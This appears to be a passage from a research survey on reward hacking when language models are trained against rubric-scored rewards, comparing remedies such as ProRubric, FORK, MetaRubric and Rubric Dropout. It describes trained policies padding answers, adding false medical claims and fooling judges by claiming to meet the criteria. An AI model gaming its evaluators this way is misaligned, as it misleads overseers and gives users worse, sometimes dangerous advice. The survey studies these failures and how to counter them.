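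$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The difference, called the self-internalization gap, is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop early. However, the practical benefit of using the gap was small. In the weak-judge medical runs, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

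The diagnostic also can't detect a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the diagnostic kept improving until the end of training, but judges who didn't see the rubric rated the answers as getting worse.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

At the end of that run, the panel compared the trained model with the untrained one on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the comparison without the rubric, they also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

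| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. GPT-5.4's evaluations showed the same general pattern in the other three runs. The decline was smallest in science with the strong judge, where the trained model still won 37.6% of comparisons. In both domains, the overall score fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one.

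Impossible criteria don't explain the result, because a single answer could satisfy most of a typical rubric, at least by the panel's scoring. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the medical rubrics and told it to remain truthful, it earned 0.75 of the available reward from the panel, compared with 0.25 without the rubrics.

The researchers instead suspect the balance of the criteria. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of correctness and prohibition criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

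### How sound criteria leave room for hacking

A rubric can leave out something important even when every criterion in it is relevant and possible to satisfy. Under the four-line fever rubric, a reply that meets all the criteria still gets full marks if it adds that aspirin is safe for babies, which is false and dangerous. It also gets full marks if it puts the urgent-care advice after ten paragraphs about the history of thermometers.

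The reward can even encourage such additions. Suppose an extra sentence has probability $q$ of meeting an unmet criterion that carries a share $v$ of the weight, and probability $e$ of being false. Suppose also that the rubric penalises false claims with a share $u$ of the weight, and that the judge notices a false claim with probability $c$. The sentence changes the expected reward by

$$qv-ecu.$$

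Without a penalty, $u$ is zero, so the sentence is worth adding however likely it is to be false. If $q$ is 10%, $v$ is 5%, $e$ is 20%, $u$ is 5% and $c$ is 50%, the gain and the loss cancel. But once the judge has found one false claim, more of them don't lower the score any further, because a yes-or-no criterion can fail only once.

The medical run shows signs of this process. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false barely varied with the presence score (−0.01). Errors therefore seem to have increased with the number of claims, without each claim becoming less reliable. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the criteria caused the change.

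Human-written rubrics may reduce the problem. The researchers also tested the trained model on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. Verdicts with and without these rubrics agreed on 58.5% of prompts that had a clear winner both times, compared with 27.8% for the RubricHub rubrics. But the prompts differed, and the model had not trained on the physicians' criteria, so it could not have learned to exploit them directly.

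### Minor points that offset a serious miss

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of reward hacking to adding up the criteria. It measures coverage by the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness by the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that the policy never trained on. After medical training with a weighted sum as the reward, Qwen3-4B's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

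Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Recommending a needless, high-risk test had almost no effect.

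The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match stages of the task. A model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as a rule that the answer fails if it delays urgent care. The group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets the whole description. If $p_j$ is the chance of meeting criterion $j$, and the chances are independent, improving criterion $i$ raises the expected reward in proportion to

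$$\prod_{j\neq i}p_j,$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. An easy point is therefore worth little if the answer will probably miss the rest of the group.

On the fever rubric, a developer might group urgent-care advice with asking for the missing facts, and fluids with plain language. Response C, which gave urgent-care advice but didn't ask for the missing facts, would fall from 0.7 to 0.2. Response D, which did neither, would also score 0.2. Grouping stops minor points from offsetting a missed criterion in the same group, but it can also remove the credit for getting one important thing right.

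The table compares ways of rewarding the same medical task, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

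Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered a third or more of the lost appropriateness, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the problem. But with ProRubric, about three fifths of the loss remained, and answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Points from one group can still make up for points lost in another. A single overall mark also worked as well as ProRubric, so strict grouping isn't essential.

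The effect depends on the domain. In science, ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while the original criteria recovered at most 3.2, whether used in groups or with one overall mark. In writing, training with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

Mild selection with a rubric may also be safer than optimizing against one with reinforcement learning. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on RubricHub's example answers, each the highest-scoring of six, appropriateness rose to 66.3. The damage occurred when reinforcement learning optimized the weighted sum over hundreds of steps.

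### Counting padding and errors

 

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eat Your Precision* that the standard reward behaves like a recall objective, measuring how much of the wanted content an answer includes and mostly ignoring whatever else it contains. Their remedy, FORK, adds precision, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct.

A judge first splits the answer into units of about one sentence. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among the units that help to meet it, so five sentences making the same point get a fifth each. Units with too little credit count as unnecessary. If $P$ is the share of units that are necessary and factually correct, and $R$ is the usual rubric reward, the new reward is

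$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. Suppose one reply to the parent meets every fever criterion in ten sentences, of which only four are necessary and correct. Another has four sentences, all necessary and correct, but omits the fluids reminder. The standard reward scores the padded reply higher, 1.0 to 0.9, while FORK with $\beta=1$ scores the short one higher, 0.95 to 0.57.

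Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and, without the rubric, compared them with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
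| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK gave up some coverage for much better precision. With $\beta=1.25$, coverage matched the standard reward at 35.8 and precision was 49.0.

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, yet they barely helped. One likely reason is that a long answer almost always fails such absolute requirements, so cutting a few bad sentences earns no extra reward. FORK's precision score, by contrast, rises with each bad sentence the policy removes.

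According to Mahmoud and colleagues, policies had learned to fool judges with long evaluations of their own work, and *AdvancedIF* (He et al., 2025) proposed adding criteria against such tricks. A criterion aimed at one recognisable trick may work better than a general demand for quality, but someone has to notice the trick first.

### Credit for missing content

FORK still relies on a judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Fan and Yoon showed how unreliable that can be with their deletion test, in which judges usually kept giving credit after the required content had gone. In their method, MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest counts:

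$$\rho=\min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\,u_{\text{present}},\,u_{\text{supported}}).$$

If a reply says that treatment depends on the baby's age but never asks how old the baby is, a generous judge might score it 0.9 for satisfaction. A presence score of 0 would remove that credit.

The method also lowers the reward for unsupported claims, padding and irrelevance. For some tasks, a small separate model must answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, which tests whether the response contains the needed facts. Between training stages, MetaRubric clarifies vague wording and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails. It accepts a new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel and a review finds the requirement unchanged.

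On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points with three policies. Much of this gain doesn't require a better rubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric.

Removing the evidence checks lowered the accuracy score on HealthBench's hard prompts by 1.22 points, while freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. Both the checks and the revisions to the criteria seem to help, although each result comes from one run. Training again with the final revised rubrics gave a score of 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO and the 13.02 from the full method, so the revised rubrics were not enough by themselves.

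### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If many prompts have a criterion such as "well organised", a policy can learn one template that satisfies it on all of them. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step, but keeps at least three. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

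If the method keeps each criterion independently, the expected advantage before standardisation is $1-f$ times its usual value. The average direction therefore stays the same, and dropout adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_{k}^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. The noise is greatest for a response whose lead depends on one heavy criterion. This may slow the learning of shortcuts, but a bad criterion still pushes the policy the wrong way on average.

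Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench's hard prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria dropped. On ResearchQA, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. Dropout slowed the decline, but even with it the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

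The smaller gains are uncertain because most settings were run only once. With the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the medical criteria gave 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% when none were dropped.

Similar criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, another can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping half of all criteria at random removes all three about 12.5% of the time, while dropping the three as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, although one would have reversed with the earlier pair of runs.

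The study also tested a simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group. The late medical average was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. This fits the concern that favoring criteria that separate responses gives more weight to those the policy is learning to exploit, though it is again a single run.

### What grounding can and cannot fix

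The remedies act on different parts of the reward.

| Part that changes | Examples | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | AdvancedIF's anti-hacking criteria, MetaRubric's revisions, ProRubric's failure clauses | The rubric omits a fault or words a requirement too loosely |
| Aggregation | ProRubric's groups, FORK | Minor points offset a serious miss, or padding costs nothing |
| Judging | A stronger judge, MetaRubric's evidence checks | The judge credits content that is absent |
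| Exposure | Rubric Dropout | One template earns the same points at every step |

Grounding mainly changes the criteria. It can remove requirements that the task doesn't need, that no honest answer can meet or that contradict the facts. *EvoRubric*'s ablations suggest that this matters, since training without the validity checker produced a policy that scored below the untrained model on a separate benchmark.

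However, a rubric can be incomplete even when each criterion is supported. A good reference answer can't reveal a missing penalty, and testing the rubric on bad answers finds only some of these gaps. Even a complete rubric depends on the judge. In *OPD Before RL*, answers earned full marks by claiming to meet the criteria. A source document can help the judge check facts, but the judge still has to read the answer correctly.

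Some other remedies depend on grounding. If a ProRubric group includes "states what is causing this baby's fever", no honest reply can earn any of that group's weight. If a rubric requires eight possible causes, FORK counts the sentences listing them as necessary. It may also count a useful warning as padding because no criterion covers it. Faulty criteria can therefore do more damage under these rewards than under a simple sum.

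None of the five main studies here trains the same policy on grounded and ungrounded versions of a rubric with the judge and aggregation held fixed. They show that reward hacking can still occur with grounded rubrics, but they don't measure how much grounding reduces it.

### How reliable are the measurements?

Most of these results assume that a stronger judge is more accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. In the two domains, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, and requiring the panel to be unanimous gave 80.5 and 80.3. The panel is a reasonable check on GPT-4o-mini, but it matched the experts hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B did. Some of the exploitation the panel found with GPT-OSS-120B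 as the judge may therefore be ordinary disagreement between judges.

The trends in the two scores are more informative than the size of the gap between them because, as *Rubric Dropout* points out, a constant bias in the judge can't make one score fall while the other rises. But a bias for or against a certain style could do so if the policy gradually adopts that style.

Judges without a rubric also favour some kinds of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues prompted their judge to score conciseness and relevance separately, and padding lowers both scores. They also told it to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers.

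The wording of the grading prompt can strongly affect win rates. Ryu and colleagues regraded several policies with a different prompt. One variant of FORK, which used precision criteria written before training, won 20.7% of comparisons under the original prompt and 88.6% under the new one. FORK itself rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. They didn't report the standard reward under the new prompt, so its 3.1% win rate under the original prompt may also depend heavily on the wording.

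The choice of judge can matter just as much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric compared the untrained model with the one trained on a weighted sum. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
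| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both rated medical answers as worse and writing as better after training, but they gave opposite results for science. Their results also differed for ProRubric in medicine, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33.1% of decided comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80.2%.

On physicians' existing HealthBench verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it scored 0.45 against 0.57. Both this test and the one by Mahmoud and colleagues used answers from models other than the trained policy. They measure how well a judge applies criteria, but not whether clinicians would prefer the trained policy's answers.

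CHERRL (2026), a test environment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, avoids some of this uncertainty. According to *Rubric Dropout*, its researchers give the judge a known bias and then detect when the policy exploits it. However, a bias they chose may be easier to detect than one nobody has noticed.
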